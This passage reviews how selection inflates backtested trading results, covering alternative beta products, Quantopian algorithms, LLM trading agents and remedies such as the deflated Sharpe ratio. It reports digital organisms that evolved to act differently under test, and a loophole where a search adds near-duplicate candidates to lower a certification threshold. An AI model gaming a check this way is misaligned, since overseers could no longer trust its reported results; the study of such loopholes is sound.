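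Blind selection can also produce behaviour that evades a test. Lehman and colleagues report that the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction still sped up, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped reproducing when they received those inputs.

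Ofria then made the inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so they had a fair chance of looking slow during the test. He solved the problem by monitoring reproduction in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

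## Records of strategies after they were selected

In large collections of real trading strategies, the strategies typically did much worse after they were selected than in their backtests, and a high backtest Sharpe ratio was little help in finding the exceptions. People designed most of these strategies, but like an evolutionary search, they tried variants and kept the ones with good backtests.

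### Four reasons for a decline

A strategy's Sharpe ratio can fall from 1.2 in its backtest to 0.3 in the years that follow for several reasons. Part of the 1.2 may have been selection luck. The strategy may have relied on a real pattern that disappeared when the market changed. Other investors may have found the same pattern and reduced the profit by trading on it. The backtest may also have set trading costs too low, which is an evaluator fault.

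A single record can't separate these causes, but across many strategies they should leave different patterns:

| Cause | When the decline begins | Which strategies decline most |
|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | When the design window ends | Those chosen from the most variants |
| Changed market | When the market changes | Those that relied on the old conditions |
| Imitators | When other investors learn of the pattern | Those that are cheap to copy |
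| Missing costs | When real trading begins | Those that trade most |

The patterns can overlap. A strategy with many adjustable settings gives its designer more variants to choose from and may also trade more often, so a large decline is expected whether the cause is luck or costs.

### Products sold by investment banks

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies known as alternative beta products. One might buy currencies with high interest rates and sell those with low ones. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their live results. According to the blog post *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), they selected these from a database of about 3,000, keeping the unique strategies that had enough data.

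LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live periods between 2005 and 2015. The median strategy lost 73% of its backtest ratio. The true loss may be larger, because products that banks withdrew soon after a bad start might not have had enough data to enter the sample.

Luck alone could explain a decline this large, but only if the banks had tested many variants. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, which gives their Sharpe ratios a standard error of about 0.3. If all of a bank's variants had a true ratio of 0.31, the bank would have to pick the best of about 300 independent variants to show a ratio of 1.20. Variants of one strategy usually resemble each other, so the bank would need to test more than that. A bank could do so, but the other causes may well also have contributed. The live years also included the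 financial crisis of 2008.

Suhonen and colleagues found that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Selection luck would produce such a difference, because a designer who makes two yes-or-no choices has four variants to pick from, while one who makes ten has 1,024. If the variants are independent and equally good, picking the best one on a 10.7-year backtest would add about 0.3 to the backtested Sharpe ratio with four variants and about 1.0 with 1,024.

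A general change in the market would not obviously hurt complex products more than simple ones, but trading costs might if the complex products traded more. Launch dates also matter, because if banks sold more complex products in later years, those products faced a different market.

### Algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of results from after the period used to develop it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

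The backtest ratio forecast the later results poorly, but six months is too short a test to show that the algorithms were all equally good. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.4. If true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of a search with some skill, even perfect knowledge of every algorithm's true ratio would explain only about 4% of the variation in six-month results.

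Wiecki and colleagues found that other features of the backtests predicted more. Volatility, the largest drawdown and hedging (taking positions that offset the market's movements) were all significant predictors. A machine learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation among algorithms not used to train it. A portfolio chosen using this model did significantly better than one of the algorithms with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

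Such a model might still be a poor fitness function. It was tested on algorithms that were not used to fit it, but many algorithms in the two groups presumably traded in the same months. If hedged strategies happened to do well in those months, a model fitted to one group could favor hedging and predict the other group's results well, even though the same preference might fail the following year.

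The strongest evidence about luck comes from comparing algorithms by how much they were backtested. The more an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. A change in the market does not readily explain this pattern, because it would affect both heavily and lightly backtested algorithms. But authors may run more backtests on complicated algorithms, or on weak ones they are trying to rescue, and these might disappoint for reasons other than luck.

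The number of backtests is also an imperfect trial count. Rerunning the same algorithm to find a software error adds a backtest without trying a new strategy, and a backtest that changes five settings at once tries only one of many possible combinations. In an evolutionary search, the computer can record every candidate it scores.

### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the effect of imitators from that of luck. They collected 97 variables, such as a company's recent price gains, that earlier researchers had reported as predictors of share returns. For each variable, they followed a portfolio that bought shares with favourable values and sold short those with unfavourable ones.

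They divided each portfolio's history into three periods: the sample that the original researchers used, the time between the end of that sample and the article's publication, and the time after publication. Average returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that earned 10% a year in the first period would earn about 7.4% in the second and 4.2% in the third.

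Luck in selection should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, so it can explain the first decline but not the second. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because part of it may come from investors who learned of a predictor from conference talks and drafts before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

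Two further findings support the role of imitators. Returns stayed higher for portfolios concentrated in risky shares that are hard to trade, where copying a strategy costs more. After publication, each predictor's portfolio moved more closely with the portfolios of other published predictors, as expected if the same investors were trading all of them.

Changes in the market are harder to rule out as a cause of the decline. The articles appeared over several decades, so no single event could coincide with every publication date. But trading became cheaper and faster over those decades, which could have reduced the returns even if nobody had read the articles. Leaving out trading costs is less likely to have caused the decline, because McLean and Pontiff calculated returns the same way in all three periods. Those costs would still reduce what an investor could keep in each period.

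These percentages do not apply directly to evolved rules. A fund that keeps its rule secret should avoid the decline that follows publication, at least until other investors find the same pattern. Luck may be a bigger problem for the fund, because a search through thousands of rules leaves more room for chance than an academic predictor, which usually sorts shares by a single variable and is tested on a long price history.

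### Language-model traders on the same prices

Researchers have recently published many trading agents in which a language model reads news and prices and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Some published tests are very small, such as that of TradingAgents, which covered three shares over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two such agents, FinMem and FinAgent.

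They first repeated FinMem's published test on four shares from October 2022 to April 2023, using two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Share | Buy-and-hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −0.34 | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Netflix | 1.33 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
| Microsoft | 0.97 | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 |
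| Average | 0.37 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The average ratio fell by more than half with one model and by more than four fifths with the other. The shares and dates were the same, so neither a changed market nor imitators can explain the drop. Trading costs probably explain little of it. Li and colleagues charged $0.0049 a share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order, or about 0.005% on an order for 100 shares at $200.

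The remaining explanations are chance and differences in the language model or software. The two repeats differed by about 1.3 on both Amazon and Microsoft, so a single run is weak evidence. Selection luck may have raised the published result, but a repeat with different models can't show whether it did.

### Longer periods and more shares

Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each share's history covered. FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64 on Tesla, compared with 0.63 for buy-and-hold, and 0.29 on Netflix, compared with 0.62. Most of the added years came before anyone had built FinMem, so imitators cannot explain the weaker results in those years. The experiment is therefore a test of whether the original dates were typical, not a record of what happened after the strategy was selected.

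The choice of shares also introduced bias, because Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft were all famous successes by the time researchers selected them. To avoid this, Li and colleagues drew five shares at random for each test window from the companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the exchange. The draws produced 91 different shares.

Buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.57 on the four famous shares and 0.32 on the random ones. The strategy was the same, so the choice of shares alone raised the ratio by 0.25. On the random shares, FinAgent scored 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language models' training data may have covered some of the test years. That should have helped the agents, so it can't explain their poor results.

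Different market conditions do not seem to explain the shortfall either, because the agents trailed buy-and-hold in years of both large gains and large losses. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buy-and-hold, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. The evidence for falling markets is limited, however, because 2008 was the only calendar year in the period with a fall that large.

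Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lack genuine skill, partly because the agents' alpha, the part of a return that market exposure does not explain, was never statistically significant. But an insignificant result can also mean that the test was too noisy to detect skill. When tested on shares that had recently risen, FinAgent had an estimated alpha of 6.6%, which would be very valuable if it were real, but the data do not reliably distinguish it from zero.

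Another gap is the number of strategies tried for each published result. Gençay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?* that Li and colleagues use broader tests to expose inflated results but do not adjust any result for the number of trials that produced it. Their retest therefore shows that the published advantage was fragile, but not how much of it came from searching through many strategies.

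### Costs that papers do not report

Researchers can only judge whether costs explain a decline if they know what the original test charged. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, checked 30 studies of language models in trading for this and other details. Counting their ratings study by study gives these totals:

| Detail | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
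| Dates of the data, or controls against future information | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Held-out test | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Trading costs or turnover | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Timing of orders | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Code, prompts or data | 7 | 11 | 12 |

None of the 30 studies gave a full account of costs, though these counts are provisional. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, reports that the scoping review by Yao, Zheng and others withholds its counts for individual details until its authors have validated them.

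Zhang audited 91 papers, using questions and methods fixed before the coding began. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51% deducted no costs, 40% charged a flat rate and 9% estimated costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months. In a test of that length, the best of 100 worthless strategies would show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0.

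More papers gave trial counts than Zhang had predicted, but 13 of the 23 that did so counted repeated runs of one configuration with different random seeds. Only the other ten gave the number of candidates or configurations they had searched. Another seven papers reported a result adjusted for multiple trials.

Of the 75 papers Zhang reviewed, 21 (28%) used some control for the possibility that the language model had read about the test period. Zhang also reports that 98% of a subset of 51 papers had no such control, but this figure is less informative because the subset leaves out papers known to have tested after the model's training ended. Testing after that date is the most common control, so leaving those papers out made a high percentage almost inevitable. Language models coded the papers, and Zhang sells research tools in this field, but a script checked every supporting quotation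 against the papers, and the data are public.

Neither audit can show how much omitting costs inflated the results. Zhang found a median Sharpe ratio of 1.62 in papers that deducted costs and 3.46 in those that did not, but the second group had only two papers. The papers also tested different strategies in different markets, so even a larger sample would not isolate the effect of omitting costs.

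Running the same strategy at several cost levels isolates the effect of trading costs. Yao and Zheng did this with a fixed formula that stood in for a language model and traded ten large American shares from January 2023 to June 2024. Without costs, the formula gained 147%, compared with 120% for buy-and-hold. Its gain fell to 131% at a cost of 0.1% per trade and to 108% at 0.25%, so it lost its lead at roughly 0.17%.

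Costs can also change the ranking of active strategies, because some trade much more than others. Without costs, a version of the formula that ignored company events gained 135%, while a simple moving-average rule gained 124%. With costs of 0.25%, both gained about 90%. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) applies the same method to twelve trading policies, using identical simulated prices and six sets of assumptions about how orders are filled.

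## Tests of ways to protect the score

Designers have tried to protect a score by correcting it for luck, restricting the data a candidate can use, limiting the search, or selecting for something other than the score. Most of these remedies address only one cause of failure.

| Remedy | Main target | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Luck in the winner's score | Evaluator faults, most formula gaps |
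| Probability of backtest overfitting | Luck in the choice of winner | Evaluator faults, formula gaps |
| Restricted inputs | Look-ahead, an evaluator fault | Luck, formula gaps |
| The Ladder | Luck from reusing held-out data | Evaluator faults, formula gaps |
| Early stopping | Luck from a long search | Loopholes that are easy to find |
| Novelty search, quality-diversity | Convergence on a single loophole | Luck in the final choice, evaluator faults |

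Changing the formula, for example to the manipulation-proof measure, can close a formula gap but does not remove luck.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A winner's Sharpe ratio is more convincing if it is well above the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this comparison into a test that also allows for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The designer records the number of trials, N, and the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. Multiplying that standard deviation by the expected-maximum factor K(N) gives the luck threshold, SR₀. The deflated ratio is then

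DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns, and γ₃ and γ₄ are their skewness and kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The ratios are per period, so daily returns need daily ratios. Φ converts the result into a probability, which is usually required to be at least 0.95.

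In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compose 100 strategies for large American shares, with 2017–2021 as the design window. The best was a contrarian strategy based on price movements and trading volume. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. The search had 102 trials on record. K(102) is 2.54, so the published threshold of 1.21 implies a standard deviation of about 0.48. With annual ratios, five years of data and returns close to normal, the test becomes

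DSR = Φ[ (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ] = Φ(1.07) = 0.86

The strategy therefore failed; it would have needed a ratio of about 1.95 to pass. If a designer had chosen the same strategy in advance and tested no others, the threshold would have been zero and the result would have been above 0.999.

On data from 2022–2025, which the search had not used, the strategy's ratio was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14. The strategy gained 4.7%, while holding the shares gained 40.8%. The later record suggests a large element of luck, but a true ratio of 1 is within the interval.

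A result of 0.86 means that a strategy with a true ratio of exactly 1.21 would score below 1.69 about 86% of the time. It is not the probability that the strategy has skill. The test is strict because it requires evidence that the winner's true ratio exceeds the average best score expected from luck, not just zero. If all 102 strategies had been worthless and independent, with the same dispersion, the best would have reached 1.69 only about 2% of the time.

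In this case, adjusting for unusual returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20 would lower the result only from 0.86 to 0.83. A strategy that collects option premiums would still look safe if the record contained no crash.

Short records make the test almost impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials and 139 test days, which put the threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of its strategies came close. Most of the trials produced measures other than Sharpe ratios, so the calculation used the theoretical standard error instead of the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials.

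Correlated trials complicate the test. *VST* (2026) reports that 47 of 852 candidate portfolios exceeded the luck threshold and argues that pure noise would not produce such a group. If the portfolios were independent and worthless, fewer than one would be expected to exceed it. But they were correlated, so many of the 47 could be close variants of one lucky portfolio.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

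Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a test based on rank. It estimates how often the best strategy on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. The procedure is:

1. Line up the returns of every strategy the search tried, day by day.
2. Cut the record into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest score on them.
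4. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks in the lower half. Suppose a search tried four strategies and the record has four blocks, with these returns in percent:

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
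|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 15 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

P has the highest total. There are six ways to choose two blocks, and three of them include block 1. In those three splits, P scores highest on the chosen blocks and lowest on the others. In the other three, Q scores highest on the chosen blocks and second-highest on the others. The probability of overfitting is therefore 3/6, or 50%, far above the 5% at which Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a result.

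They prefer this procedure to a single held-out window because researchers usually know how markets behaved in the held-out years, a good strategy can do badly in one unlucky window, and a short window provides little evidence. They also object that a held-out test ignores the number of trials. That objection does not apply to a window that played no part in the search, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance however many candidates the search scored.

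The procedure can miss poor strategies because it compares candidates only by rank. Gençay's strategy with the ratio of 1.69 had an overfitting probability of 1%, yet it did badly afterwards. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could outrank them without being good. A search could even lower its measured overfitting probability by adding strategies that lose money in every block.

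Gençay also ran a search on funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The probability was 80%, and the winner's ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23. The high probability was a useful warning in this case, but one success and one failure are too few to establish how reliable the measure is.

### A strategy that sees tomorrow's return

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest lets a strategy use information that was not yet available. For example, a rule might buy at this morning's opening price if this evening's closing price is higher. To test whether statistical corrections catch this fault, Gençay planted a strategy that had access to the next day's return.

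Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the design window and 51.5 on the held-out window. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, and it also passed the test for backtest overfitting. These tests estimate how much of a score could be luck, but the leak produced repeatable gains within a faulty simulation. The held-out window had the same leak, so it offered no protection either.

A designer would probably investigate a ratio of 35, but smaller leaks are less obvious. Suppose a strategy takes random positions on nine days out of ten and uses the next day's return to choose its position on the tenth. If returns are normal, its annual ratio is about 1.3, which could be mistaken for skill.

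Gençay's remedy was to make look-ahead impossible to express. The language model builds a strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools add an approved input, combine inputs or choose a type of portfolio. The list of approved inputs excludes those that use future prices, and the server checks every call against it. Time shifts can only go backwards. The backtest calculates a signal from data up to the end of one day and holds the resulting position from the next day.

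Since every candidate passes through the same program, the system also has a complete record of trials for the deflated ratio. With these tools, 99 of the model's 100 proposals were valid. An earlier version without the checks produced no valid proposals in 60 attempts. All 60 failed because of invalid names or settings, so the comparison shows that the tools prevent wasted proposals, but it doesn't show that models often propose leaks.

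The restriction also rules out useful strategies that need inputs outside the list. It depends on the list being correct, because if someone approves an input with the wrong date, every candidate can use the leak. It can't remove what the language model may have learned about the test years from its training text. It also doesn't fix the choice of shares, which Gençay took from a recent list of companies, so most companies that had failed were missing.

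Other evaluator faults can survive corrections for multiple trials. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every such correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program. Running the winning strategy in a second program is a simple check, provided the two programs do not share the same faulty data.

### When the threshold becomes a target

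Designers normally calculate the deflated ratio after a search ends. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay moved the luck threshold into the search itself. A candidate becomes the new best only if it beats the previous best and exceeds the current threshold:

threshold = standard deviation of the scores so far × K(N)

The system checks the winner against the final threshold when the search ends. If the winner fails, the system reports that it found no strategy it could certify.

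This arrangement creates a new loophole, because adding a mediocre candidate can lower the threshold. Suppose N trials are on record and the next one's score equals their average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the divisor in the sample variance rises from N − 1 to N, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √((N − 1)/N), or roughly 1 − 1/(2N).

The count factor K(N) grows approximately like √(2 ln N). Dividing the derivative of this expression by the expression itself gives 1/(2N ln N), the proportion by which one more trial raises K. The combined change is

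relative change in threshold ≈ −1/(2N) + 1/(2N ln N)

This is negative whenever N is greater than e, or 2.718. At 100 trials, the lower dispersion reduces the threshold by 0.50% and the higher count raises it by 0.11%, so the threshold falls by about 0.39%. A near-duplicate of a mediocre strategy has almost the same effect, but a near-duplicate of an exceptionally good or bad one raises the threshold. At 100 trials, the dividing line is about 0.9 standard deviations from the average.

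Many small reductions in the threshold add up. If 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.40, the threshold is 0.40 × 2.07, or 0.83. Adding 30 more trials that each score the average lowers the standard deviation to 0.28 and the threshold to 0.28 × 2.35, or 0.66. A strategy that scores 0.75 would have failed before the additions and would pass after them, with no new evidence about the strategy itself.

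Gençay proposed two defences. The first, a variance floor, sets a minimum of 0.12 for the variance of the Sharpe ratios (a standard deviation of 0.35). In the example, this would keep the threshold at about 0.81. The second prevents the threshold from falling, so it would stay at 0.83.

To test them, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted a scripted flood of 30 near-average near-duplicates at trial 30.

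| Threshold | Median fall during the flood | Searches with a certification after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.178 | 4 of 12 |
| Variance floor | 0.054 | 1 of 12 |
| Cannot fall | None | 1 of 12 |

The replays confirm the arithmetic on realistic scores, but a script added the duplicates. Evidence that a language model would add them itself is weak. Near-duplicates made up 69% of GPT-4.1's candidates when it could see the undefended threshold, 65% when it saw only ordinary results, and 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure is the median of only three runs. The four-point difference between the first two shrank to one point or zero when Gençay used other definitions of a near-duplicate.

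Genetic programming could lower an undefended threshold without reasoning about it. As a population converges, crossover produces many similar rules, which can reduce the dispersion of their scores. The average score also rises, but the formula assumes that worthless candidates average zero. Gençay did not test a genetic search, but a designer who used this threshold in one would have good reason to add both defences.

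If the threshold cannot fall, one unusual candidate can raise it permanently, so a search that already has a promising strategy gains by avoiding unusual candidates. Replacing N with the number of effectively independent trials would make the loophole worse, because near-duplicates would then lower both the dispersion and the count.

### What the stricter searches found

Gençay ran 53 searches, mostly of about 100 candidates each, with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. All 16 searches without the threshold selected a strategy. Of the 37 searches with the threshold, 36 produced no certified strategy. The one certified strategy had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

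The threshold changed how often a search ended with an endorsement but did not lead to better strategies. Every held-out interval in the study included zero, so the later data did not contradict any of the refusals. But the intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, too wide to rule out valuable skill. An S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 over the same four years, and its interval would also include zero.

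The experiment tested one author's system, with three to five runs per version. It included no strategy with known skill, so it cannot show how many good strategies the threshold would reject, and a program that rejected everything would have produced nearly the same result.

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, addressed that problem by planting real advantages in artificial data. Each simulation had 40 strategies, of which five had a constant extra return. An ordinary search picked the one with the highest Sharpe ratio over 322 training days. A stricter version accepted only strategies that passed four tests. They had to have:

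- a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95
- a positive average return in at least three of four sub-periods
- a positive average without the five best days
- enough observations for the size of their average return

The table shows the results of 400 simulations at each strength. The t-statistic is the expected value for a strategy with real skill.

| True extra return per year | t-statistic | Wrong picks, ordinary search | Simulations in which the tests accepted a strategy | Wrong picks among those accepted |
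|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20.2% | 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40.3% | 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 80.6% | 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng writes that the tests eliminated false discoveries when the signals were weak, but the first row contradicts this. The 40% in that row is very imprecise, because the tests accepted a strategy in only about seven simulations.

A low error rate could simply mean that the tests accept very few strategies. Zheng therefore compared them with a coin flip that accepted the ordinary search's pick as often as the tests did. Over many simulations, this control must have the same error rate as the ordinary search, which was 24% in the second row. The tests accepted about 19 strategies in that row, all correct. With a 24% error rate, 19 correct picks out of 19 would occur about once in 200 attempts, so the tests probably provided useful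 information.

The tests also rarely accepted a skilled strategy. In the second row, they did so in fewer than 5% of simulations, while the ordinary search found one in 76%. Testing may still be worthwhile if a bad strategy could lose a lot of money, but not if a designer can try several cheaply. One in eight strategies had real skill in these simulations. If skill is rarer in an actual search, more of the ordinary search's picks will lack it, and the case for testing is stronger.

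Zheng also found that the deflated ratio rejected every skilled strategy, even at a t-statistic of 4, when it used total returns. The market's daily standard deviation was 2.08%, compared with 0.7% for each strategy's own movements, so market noise reduced the apparent t-statistic to about a third of its value. Subtracting the market return from each strategy's return solved the problem. A designer could easily have mistaken the rejections for evidence that the strategies were poor.

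A grade that combines several tests can still forecast poorly. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) presents one that includes the deflated ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting. The grade uses the effective number of independent trials, which is reasonable after a search has ended. According to Zheng, its developers calibrated it on 359,062 backtests, but in a test on real markets its rank correlation with later performance was only 0.013 (p = 0.40).

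### Reusing held-out data

Once a designer uses results on held-out data to guide the search, as Seshadri and later Sharma and Shroff did, those data no longer provide an independent test. The safest remedy is fresh data, but daily prices accumulate slowly.

Organisers of machine learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same hidden data. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed limiting this feedback with a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

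Suppose the best published Sharpe ratio is 0.80 and a new score must beat it by a step of 0.10 to replace it. A strategy that scores 0.86 leaves the published figure at 0.80, while one that scores 0.95 raises it to 0.95. Because smaller gains don't change the published figure, the designer cannot use a long series of tiny changes to learn the random quirks of the held-out data.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains why this works. In a competition scored by an error rate between 0 and 1, a step of 0.1 means the leaderboard can change at most ten times, however many models people submit. If scores also move in steps of 0.1, about 130 bits are enough to describe the results of 1,000 submissions, compared with about 10,000 bits if every score were published to three decimal places. With fewer possible sequences of results, entrants have fewer ways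 to fit their models to the hidden data.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. It also assumes that the organiser controls access. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that someone with several accounts can extract more information. The amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and halving the permitted error multiplies that amount by about eight.

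Blum and Hardt report that the method worked well on submissions from an actual competition. The case for using it in trading is weaker, because a Sharpe ratio has no fixed upper limit and its standard error is 0.45 with five years of data. A step of 0.10 would therefore often accept lucky improvements, while a step of 1 would stop most of them but also hide most genuine ones.

Gençay tried a related form of feedback on the design window, telling the language model only whether a candidate had beaten the best so far by at least 0.10. The three searches produced no certified candidates, and their median held-out ratio was 0.01. These results are no evidence that the method helps a trading search, but three runs are too few to dismiss it.

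### Stopping the search early

The simplest way to reduce selection luck is to try fewer strategies. *STATS 207 L18* (Donoho, 2020) reprints an article that recommends testing no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data. Beyond that, according to the article, a designer is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. This overstates the danger, because the expected best ratio among 45 worthless strategies is 1.0, but the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is about 44%.

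Gençay tested a rule that, unlike a fixed limit, depends on how the search is going. It stops the search once the luck threshold has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. It ended each of three searches after eight or nine trials, at a cost of about $0.10 instead of $1.80. The selected strategies had held-out results similar to those from full searches.

An adaptive budget did not stop any of the three searches early. It started with 100 credits, deducted one per trial and added 20 for each improvement that exceeded the threshold. Each search received the 20 credits once and ran to the limit, although the improvement that triggered the reward failed the final check.

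Stopping early makes sense when a search has nothing to find, but otherwise it may discard the benefit of evolution, because the first candidates are random or conventional and their descendants may be much better. In the bitcoin search by Kvasiuk and colleagues, simulated held-out profit rose sharply as the search continued. In Gençay's replay of recorded searches, the three-trial rule stopped every search within 16 new candidates. A genetic search with a population of 500 would still have been scoring its first generation at that point.

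Allen and Karjalainen's rule of stopping after 25 generations without improvement gives breeding more time to work, but it needs years of data for selection, which cannot then serve as a held-out test. Neither stopping early nor waiting longer helps if the first few candidates already exploit a loophole, such as never trading.

### Selecting for new behaviour

Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, for example by the share of days a strategy is in the market. A candidate's novelty score is its average distance from its nearest neighbours, which can include earlier candidates kept in an archive. If a strategy is in the market on 90% of days and its two nearest neighbours are in the market on 70% and 60%, its novelty score is 25 percentage points.

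When a search rewards novelty, a loophole cannot easily take over the population. The first strategy that never trades may be novel, but a second copy has a distance of zero from the first, so it is less novel. The search may also keep an unprofitable strategy that a search for profit would have discarded and whose parts later prove useful.

The novelty score does not reward profit, so a rule such as buying on every seventh Tuesday may score well without being useful. The description of behaviour used to measure novelty is also a proxy, and a search can satisfy it with trivial differences. To find a strategy worth trading, the designer eventually has to rank the candidates by profit or another financial score, and strategies that exploit the usual loopholes in that score can then rank highest.

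Quality-diversity methods seek both high scores and variety by keeping the best-scoring strategy of each kind. Yun and colleagues' grid, which has a cell for each kind, is an example, but their test was too short to show whether it improved held-out results. The original score still decides which strategy survives in each cell, so a strategy that exploits a loophole can survive in its own cell even if it cannot spread to the others.

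Diversity can also increase selection luck. Near-duplicates tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so a lucky high score was less likely among the 100 candidates in one of Gençay's searches than it would be among 100 more diverse ones. The designer would have to require a higher score from the winner of the more diverse search.
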